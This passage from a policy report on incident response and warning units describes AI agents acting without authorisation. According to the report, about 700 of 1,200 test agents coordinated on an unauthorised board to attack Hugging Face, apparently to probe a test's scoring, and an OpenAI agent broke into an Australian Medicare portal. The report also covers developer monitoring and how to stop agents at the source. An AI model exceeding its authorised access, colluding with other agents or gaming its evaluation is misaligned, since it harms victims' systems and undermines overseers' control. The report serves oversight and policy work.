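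For at least four days, the victim knew about the attack and the developer had the records that could explain it, but nobody had linked the attack to those records. A national unit could have shortened this period by asking every large developer on 16 July whether it had run agents with cyber skills on the dates of the attack. Hugging Face could have supplied a few network addresses and times for the developers to search for.

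The independent reports also contained information that would have helped responders in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Stopping a single agent would therefore have achieved little, and deleting the board would have destroyed much of the evidence. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked, so an investigator looking for a thief or a foreign spy would have assumed the wrong motive.

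### The Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its old records for other cases of agents acting without authorisation. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the search found an agent had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not noticed the breach.

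The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct much of this timeline, which is in Australian time.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | An agent researching medical spending broke into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | OpenAI |
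| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public | Still only OpenAI, because nobody had read the email |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff found the email during a daily check | Services Australia's cyber team |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Cyber Security Centre | The national cyber agency |
| About 19 September | The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | The centre of government |
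| 22 September | OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing | The government was now confident that it knew what the agent had done |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | The public |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date of the agent's break-in. If the break-in and the email are both dated in Australian time, the gap is 83 days. OpenAI took 54 of those days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news from an inbox to the Prime Minister's office.

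The damage was small. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to share even partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI staff contacted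 technical staff because they had treated the breach as a technical matter.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm sounds if they misuse the internet. He said this let the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The case shows that a developer can report a breach before it has finished investigating, though one case doesn't prove that the new system is reliable.

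The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security centre, but the email went to an inbox that often received hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. Forwarding the inbox to the night shift would have cost very little.

### What the law required and what the inquiry has found

None of the AI reporting deadlines described earlier clearly applied to the Medicare breach. New York's law was not yet in force, California's mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the European code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches probably did not cover an Australian statistics portal. Companies in Australia could choose whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*.

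If California's 15-day deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 17 August. But these deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident, so neither would have shortened the 54 days before discovery. A government that wants earlier reports also has to require developers to monitor their own agents.

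Australia ordered a rapid review of the case in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. It has not published the full report, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the report found Australia's cyber protections to be very good. The review was also supposed to examine why security agencies had missed the breach, but the government has not published its answer.

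News reports differ on whether Australia has committed to mandatory incident reporting. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would make immediate reporting mandatory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only asks officials to consider reporting deadlines, without creating a duty or setting a start date. Both can be true because ministers have announced plans that go further than the recommendation. They want a new regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly, and they intend to introduce legislation in 2027.

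It is also unsettled whether OpenAI broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but the federal police's reason for not investigating was only that nobody had formally reported a crime. The review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. HeadTopics adds that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Without that protection, the new offence would give developers a strong reason not to report incidents.

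### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In the PHP emergency, AI helped people find the security flaws, and there was no single attacker to stop. Researchers at the security company Calif, working with OpenAI, reported a critical flaw in PHP on 11 August. Wiz, a security company owned by Google's parent, reported another on 24 August, according to Hindustan Times' *Security flaws in PHP programming language sparks worldwide concerns*. Both flaws, which together became known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

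The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, planned to release fixes on Thursday 22 October. Information about the flaw had already begun to spread on online forums when Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack on Tuesday. The foundation brought the release forward to Wednesday morning, US time. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* reports that the NSA warned organisations shortly before the release to install the fixes immediately or take their servers offline. Britain's NCSC and CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for the EU's institutions, also issued warnings.

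Many organisations went offline. According to Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk*, they included the Dutch government portal Overheid.nl, the Port of Rotterdam and several Dutch hospital websites, and the Danish IT company Kombit shut down several services. British and Australian government bodies also took sites down.

On 17 October, four days before the public learned of the flaws, Amazon recorded an attempt to use them against one of its decoy systems. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that, after disclosure, attempts rose from thousands to tens of thousands within minutes and soon reached millions. CISA confirmed exploitation the following week by adding both flaws to its public list.

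At the time of that confirmation, researchers had seen attackers run code on decoys deliberately made easy to attack, but O'Reilly knew of no confirmed breach of a real organisation. He cautioned that victims often surface weeks or months later. During such an emergency, a unit should report attempts, successful attacks on decoys and breaches of real systems separately. Anyone who saw only one statement on the day of the release could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, because the head of the PHP Foundation said there was no evidence of working exploits, while Amazon said that attackers were exploiting the flaws broadly.

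The shutdowns were probably justified for servers that held sensitive data or connected to an internal network. Not everyone could install the fix, since about 1.5 million of the 2.6 million systems in one count reported running versions of PHP for which no fix existed. Staying online was less risky for a site that only displayed public information and ran on a server with no other connections.

The attempt on 17 October also suggests a better way to manage an embargo. While a critical flaw is secret, the unit could ask a few companies that run decoys to look for attacks that match it. A match would be a reason to release the fix early. The unit should choose very few companies, because they would have to know something about the flaw. It should also write its public warning at the start of the embargo, because it may need to publish at an hour's notice.

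### When the attacker is an autonomous agent

An AI agent can work through the night and try many approaches at once, so responders may have only hours to act, as the ARTEX attacks showed. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. He was probably comparing averages, and the time may vary widely between flaws, but a unit that meets once a day would be too slow to respond within 10 hours.

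Responsibility is also harder to establish. The Medicare agent was instructed to research spending, and Marles stressed that nobody had asked it to break in. Investigators normally try to identify an attacker from motives, tools and past behaviour. With an agent, they also need to know which model it used, who was running it and what its instructions were. A person may have ordered the attack, or the agent may have chosen it to finish a harmless task. The victim usually can't tell which, because the evidence is in the records of whoever ran the agent.

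When an AI agent is carrying out an attack, somebody may be able to stop it at its source. If a developer is running the agent in a test, it can shut down the whole test and protect every target at once. If a customer is running the agent through the developer's service, the developer can suspend the account. If an attacker is running an open-weight model on a computer they control, the developer can't shut it down, so responders have to block the attack at the victim's end or persuade the company that hosts the computer to disconnect it. The unit should therefore first call whoever can stop the agent, even if it isn't yet clear who is to blame.

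Shutting an agent down doesn't repair what it has already changed or reveal who else it attacked. OpenAI said it was using around 7,000 specialised chips and spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for misaligned behaviour. No national unit could run such a search itself, but a unit can help a developer search faster by supplying the victim's network address and the approximate time of the attack.

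### A procedure from first report to closure

The procedure below keeps the playbook's emphasis on sharing information and adds the decisions that the playbook leaves to others. The suggested times are for a serious case and count from the first report.

| Step | What the unit does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Calls the sender on a number it already has, and asks the apparent victim to check one specific fact | 1 hour |
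| Name a lead | Puts one person in charge, with a deputy for the next shift, and tells the other agencies who they are | 1 hour |
| Contain | Asks whoever runs the agent to stop it and keep all records, and asks the victim to isolate the affected system | 2 hours |
| Notify | Tells the victim, the national cyber agency and the minister's office what is known and what isn't | 4 hours |
| Share indicators | Sends technical traces of the attack to developers, ISACs and likely targets | 12 hours, with corrections every day |
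| Escalate | Hands the lead to the government's crisis centre if the incident meets an agreed condition | At any time |
| Recover | Checks that the victim has removed anything the intruder left, fixed the flaw and restored the service | Days or weeks |
| Review | Publishes what happened and makes a named person responsible for each improvement | 30 days after containment |

The unit can start one step before finishing the previous one. A plausible report is enough reason to ask a developer to pause a test, because a pause does the developer little harm if the alarm is false. The unit needs stronger evidence before it asks a hospital to disconnect its booking system. To avoid being fooled by hoaxes, the unit should agree on named contacts with each developer in advance and give those contacts a phone number that someone answers at night.

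The lead should come from the unit or the national cyber agency, because the victim and the developer may each want to blame the other. The lead also has to agree with them on when to publish. In the Medicare case, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Other organisations that could still be in danger need a private warning, even if the announcement has to wait.

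The conditions for escalation should be simple enough for a tired duty officer to apply. They might be a danger to life, victims in two or more sectors, an agent that keeps working after its operator has tried to stop it, or a developer that hasn't answered within an hour. The first incident of its kind should also be escalated. The Medicare breach did little damage, but it was reportedly the first by an AI agent on an Australian government system, and the Prime Minister's office should not have waited nine days to hear about it.

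The unit can close a case once the agent has stopped, the victim has recovered, and someone has checked for other victims, a step that is easy to skip. When Australia announced the Medicare breach, Marles said the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government sites, some of it not public.

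### Britain's plans for agent incidents and near misses

Britain is still working out a procedure of this kind. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that an attack similar to Australia's was "likely, if not inevitable", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The NCSC and AISI are working on agent incidents, and the government is considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control.

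The plans also cover near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also fears that a duty to report would fall only on operators. Her fear has some basis, because the Cabinet Office said that it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them", but did not mention developers.

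The Medicare case shows why this omission matters. A duty on the victim, Services Australia, would have achieved nothing before 10 September, because it didn't yet know about the breach.

Near misses are even harder for victims to report. Before the agent broke into the Medicare portal, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The attempt may have looked to the institute like one of thousands of refused requests. OpenAI's records of the agent's work could have shown what it was trying to do, and an alarm at that point might have prevented the breach.

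A British duty to report should therefore cover developers as well as operators. It would be harder to enforce against an American company than against a British hospital, but the main companies may not resist. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents.

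## Measuring whether the unit works

An auditor needs to know whether a warning unit's warnings were right, whether they came in time and whether anyone acted on them. The number of bulletins shows how hard the staff work, but they can be busy without protecting anyone. The unit should define its measures before it opens, because later its staff will be tempted to count whatever has gone well.

Programmes without such figures are hard to defend. In 2026 CISA ended six free programmes that assessed infrastructure operators' security. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs criticised the timing, but conceded in Global Security Mag's *CISA cuts critical infrastructure security services, concerns grow over the shrinking agency* that no public data showed how many operators had used the programmes or what difference they had made.

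### Five measures

Lead time is the time between when an operator receives a usable warning and when the first harm occurs. The unit should measure from receipt because a danger it discovers in March but doesn't announce until May is one its warning can't help operators prepare for in April. An average can hide late warnings, so the unit should also report how many operators had enough time to make the recommended change.

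The share of warnings borne out is the number of warnings that came true divided by the number whose deadline has passed. The share of events foreseen is the number of harmful events the unit warned about in time divided by the total number of harmful events. A unit can improve the first figure by warning only when it is certain, and the second by warning about everything, so it should publish the two together.

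The time from report to action runs from the finder's first message until an operator has made the recommended change. The unit should record when it read the report, when it sent the warning and when the operator opened it. If a water plant takes action nine days after the first message, these times show whether the delay was in the unit's inbox or at the plant.

The number of operators who acted on a warning means little without the number who needed to act. If a warning goes to 2,000 operators, 250 of them have the faulty product, and 150 of those fix it, then 60% of the operators who needed to act did so. The other 1,750 are left out of the calculation because they had nothing to fix.

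### An invented year of warnings

In this invented example, a unit issues 12 warnings in a year. Five prove correct, and three other events happen that the unit did not warn of. The unit is therefore right in 5 of its 12 warnings (42%) and foresees 5 of the 8 events (63%).

These scores depend on facts that may emerge later. Each row of the table changes one fact in the original example.

| What the auditor learns | Warnings borne out | Events foreseen |
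|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Two more events happened that nobody had noticed | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| One correct warning reached operators after the harm | 5 of 12 (42%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Two of the seven "false" warnings prevented attacks | 7 of 12 (58%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

A score of 42%, or five of 12 warnings coming true, may be good. If the unit put the chance of an attack at 40% in each warning, about five should have come true, so it judged the danger well, but if it called each attack "highly likely (80–90%)", it was badly overconfident. An auditor should therefore compare results with the stated probabilities. A unit should sometimes send a low-effort private alert even when the chance of an attack is only 10%, and the auditor should take this into account.

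Twelve warnings are also too few to show a trend. At 95% confidence, 5 successes in 12 are consistent with a true rate of about 15% to 72%, and 5 in 8 with about 24% to 91%. If the unit scored 50% the next year, nobody could tell whether it had improved. Response times provide more data, because a single warning can produce hundreds of them.

Someone outside the unit should judge whether each warning came true, using its original wording. Otherwise staff may count a warning about water companies as correct because someone attacked a hospital.

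### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

If operators respond to a unit's warning of an attack by disconnecting the vulnerable device and the attackers give up, no damage occurs and the warning looks just like a false alarm. A unit that judges its warnings only by the damage that follows will therefore score its most successful ones lowest, and its staff may learn to prefer threats that nobody can stop.

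The unit can partly solve this problem by warning about attempted attacks as well as harm. If attackers try a device after its operator has fixed it, the device's records may show failed logins, and decoy systems can detect other attackers. The unit should then count the warning as correct and note that the attack failed. This doesn't help if the attackers saw the warning and never tried.

Comparison groups can reveal some of these hidden successes. Suppose 200 operators act on a warning and 2 of them suffer a break-in, while 100 ignore it and 6 do. At the second group's rate, the first would have had 12 break-ins, so the warning seems to have prevented 10. But operators who act on warnings probably have better security anyway, and might have avoided some of those break-ins without the warning.

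The unit can make the comparison fairer when it has more operators to call than it can reach in a day. It should call those in greatest danger immediately and the rest in random order. Among the rest, any later difference between operators called on Monday and those called on Wednesday is then more likely to come from the call. No operator waits longer than the staff shortage already requires. The method needs many operators and a fairly common kind of attack, so it will rarely work for biological threats.

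For rare threats, the unit has to rely more on exercises. Mehta proposes measuring how long a team takes to assess a report, how many defenders make the recommended change, how long an intruder stays in the system, and the quality of what the developer discloses. He would compare teams that follow his procedure with teams that respond as they do now. Exercises show whether people can do the work, but participants know something is coming and may respond faster than usual.

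Staged reports avoid this problem. With a developer's agreement, an auditor sends the unit a realistic report of an invented danger and times the response. A staged email to the Services Australia inbox would have shown that staff checked it only once a day. In a sewage-monitoring programme, the auditor could add a harmless, known genetic sequence to some samples and count how many the laboratory flags. The auditor knows which reports and samples are staged, and so can calculate exactly what share of them staff miss. Someone must be ready to stop the test before a hospital acts on a false alarm.

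### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016, after the 2015 information-sharing law required the government to set up a way to receive companies' threat data. Participants send and receive technical signs of attack, such as malicious network addresses, in a format that security software can read. The service is free and was meant to let one organisation's discovery protect the others almost at once.

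CISA mainly counted participants and indicators. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

| Year | Direct participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
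| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators shared recovered in 2024, but participation did not. One security company that joined in March 2024 supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal one. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The official total adds the collections together, and the company supplied about 4.4 million indicators to each. The matching numbers suggest that these were the same indicators, in which case the total counts them twice.

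The collapse in 2022 had a similar cause. A federal partner that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped, and the federal collection shrank by 99%. In both years, the total mostly reflected a single contributor's activity.

The quality of the indicators was a problem from early on. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) drew on interviews with eight participating organisations. Most indicators lacked the context needed for a decision, such as why an address was dangerous or whether it still was. Some were harmless addresses that set off alarms in participants' security tools. The inspectors could not verify how many indicators CISA had shared, because CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and gave the inspectors contradictory documents. In 2018, a staff shortage had led CISA to shut down the dashboard that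 reported such figures.

CISA upgraded the system in March 2022 and added a score that shows whether other sources support an indicator. By 2025, its officials said the volume bothered participants less than the difficulty of picking out what mattered to their sector. Smaller organisations had also lacked the staff to convert their own findings into the required format.

These numbers understate the case for AIS. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015* notes that companies had no readily available way to share such information before the law. The count of direct participants also leaves out the many organisations that receive the data through ISACs and commercial services. SANS, a security training organisation, noted that the inspector general's critical 2024 review rested on a sharp fall in participation and sharing, and on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants.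 Neither finding shows whether the data helped the recipients.

Users interviewed for the 2025 review called AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the inspectors approached gave any feedback, and none of the 10 was a federal agency. Satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. The inspectors also checked 34 unclassified indicators and found that CISA had shared them promptly and adequately. These findings don't show how many operators blocked an attack because of AIS, which is the figure needed to settle whether it works.

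AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant in 2024. At that budget, the cost per indicator would have fallen from about $11 in 2023 to just over $1 in 2024, almost entirely because one company joined. An auditor who judged the programme by cost per indicator would have wrongly concluded that the programme as a whole had become much more efficient.

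In 2025 CISA said it had no near-term plan to close AIS and would finish weighing the system's costs and benefits by June 2026. It does not appear to have published the result. In its October 2026 strategy, CISA promises to start a review of all its core services within 60 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. The House's defence bill would require the government to keep some means of sharing indicators in real time, MeriTalk reports, so real-time sharing may continue even if AIS closes.

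### BioWatch

The Department of Homeland Security started BioWatch in 2003 to detect an airborne biological attack early enough to treat people before they fell ill. Devices in more than 30 American cities draw air through filters. Staff collect the filters by hand, and laboratories test them for the genetic material of selected pathogens. Results can take up to 36 hours after a release.

In a 2015 audit, GAO reported that BioWatch had produced 149 positive results between 2003 and 2014, none of which came from an attack. The Department of Homeland Security objected to calling them false alarms, because the laboratories had usually found real genetic material from organisms found naturally in the environment. That supports the accuracy of the laboratories' work, but a mayor needs to know whether someone has attacked the city. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2012 that officials had never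 evacuated people or handed out emergency medicine because of a BioWatch result.

On the measures above, none of the 149 alarms was borne out, and nobody can calculate the share of attacks foreseen because there were no attacks. The programme therefore needed another test of success, but GAO found that the department had never set technical requirements for the system, such as the size of release it must detect and how reliably. The department had tested the equipment but could not say what the results meant for a real attack.

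The department had meanwhile tried to buy a faster version that would analyse the air inside the device. GAO warned in 2012 that officials had approved this version, at an estimated lifetime cost of $5.8 billion, without first establishing that they needed it. The department cancelled it in 2014. A later replacement project was to use sensors that monitor the air continuously for anything unusual, but GAO reported in 2021 that the project faced technical difficulties.

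### The National Biosurveillance Integration Center

Congress gave the National Biosurveillance Integration Center its legal mandate in 2007. The center, also part of Homeland Security, was supposed to combine other agencies' data on people, animals, plants, food and the environment to notice an outbreak sooner than any one agency could. A fusion center for AI threats has a similar task.

The center depended on agencies that had little reason to help it. In 2009, GAO found that they had supplied little of the data and few of the staff the center needed. In 2015, GAO found that some of the necessary data did not exist in a usable form and that agencies were reluctant to share other data. Few partners thought they learned anything new and important from the center's reports. GAO set out several options, from strengthening the center's role as an analyst to repealing the law behind it.

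GAO relied largely on interviews with those partners, who might be reluctant to praise a rival. But the center's purpose was to give them new information, so their opinion matters more here than it would for most agencies. In 2017, the department moved the center and BioWatch into a new office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The GAO audits date from 2009 to 2021, so they are better evidence of how such programmes go wrong than of how well these two work in 2026.

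### Signs of failure

The three programmes differed in technology and subject, but a new unit could repeat any of their failures. The limits in the table are illustrative.

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stop contributing | Fewer organisations send a report each quarter, even if the total volume rises | Call those that stopped and ask why |
| Data arrive without context | Recipients filter out the unit's messages or ask what they mean | Reject any item without a date, a reason and an affected sector |
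| People ignore alarms | A smaller share of recipients takes any step after each alarm | Agree beforehand what each kind of alarm requires |
| Agencies duplicate work | Partners have already seen most of what the unit sends them | Stop the duplicate product, or give one agency the task |
| The unit depends on those it watches | One company supplies over a third of its data, funds or model access | Find other suppliers and publish the share |

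Participants who receive indicators without context have less reason to stay, and as they leave, the unit depends more on those who remain. This dependence is harder to correct when only a few companies have what the unit needs, as with the AI companies that support Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.

Repeated advice from auditors is another sign of trouble. DHS OIG (2020) told CISA to hire staff and get AIS participants to share more. It gave similar advice in 2022, and in 2025 an earlier recommendation to recruit and keep participants was still open. CISA had agreed with most or all of the recommendations each time. The legislature should ask for a list of open recommendations more than two years old and the name of the person responsible for each.

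### Who should check the unit

The legislature decides whether the unit deserves its powers and money. A few members need access to secret warnings, since a committee can't judge the unit's warnings if it sees only the successful ones. Mehta recommends clauses that end a unit's powers unless the legislature renews them, so that the unit doesn't outlive its purpose by default. The 2015 information-sharing law shows the danger of such clauses, because it has lapsed twice while Congress argued over other matters. A better rule would let the unit's powers to demand information expire, but keep the legal protection for companies that have already shared it.

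An auditor needs the original records to check the numbers, so the unit should keep a log that nobody can alter, with the time of every report, warning and reply. Because information passes between agencies, one agency's auditor may see only part of its route. The 2015 law dealt with this by requiring the inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments to report jointly every two years. Their findings need careful reading, because in one earlier joint report they judged sharing "adequate" while describing barriers that Mondaq called significant.

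A privacy body should examine what the unit collects about individuals. AIS software flags possible personal information for a person to review, and CISA officials told inspectors that sharing had harmed nobody's privacy in 2023 or 2024. Because this is the agency's own account, the privacy body should draw its own sample of messages, including those the software passed without human review. It should also be able to punish any use of the data for other purposes, since a government could use a safety channel to spy on or pressure companies.

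Outside scientists can check whether the unit's tests measure what it claims, which auditors and legislators usually can't. But many of the best qualified scientists work for AI companies or sell security services. RAND faced this problem with the paper by Gekker and colleagues, so it told the reviewers about the authors' commercial interests and asked whether the method could have favoured those interests. A unit can ask its reviewers the same question about its suppliers. Mehta would also require officials to wait before taking jobs at AI laboratories and to disclose private meetings with companies.

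He suggests an oversight board with seats for developers and civil society. Developers would be the first to notice impractical rules, but a company should not vote on a finding about itself or see a competitor's reports.

### What the unit can publish

The unit can publish most performance figures without revealing secrets. These include how many warnings it sent, how many came true, how many events it missed, and its typical response times. DHS OIG published the number of active security clearances and the share of data from the dominant AIS contributor without naming any person or company. The inspectors' joint review for 2023 and 2024 also has a public version, Department of Commerce OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). Gold Eagle has yet to publish how many flaws it has received or fixed, but it could do the same.

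If a unit reports one biological incident in March, journalists may be able to identify the hospital. When counts are this small, the unit can combine several months' counts or publish a range, and let the auditor confirm the exact number.

Outsiders can't tell whether the unit later rewrote a secret warning to match events. The unit can solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text, on the day of the warning. Changing a single word changes the code, and nobody can work out the text from it if the unit adds a long string of random characters to the text before calculating the code. When the warning no longer needs to be secret, perhaps two years later, the unit releases the text and the random characters, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. To stop the unit from releasing only its successes, an auditor should confirm that every secret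 warning has a published code, and that the unit eventually releases them all or explains why it can't.
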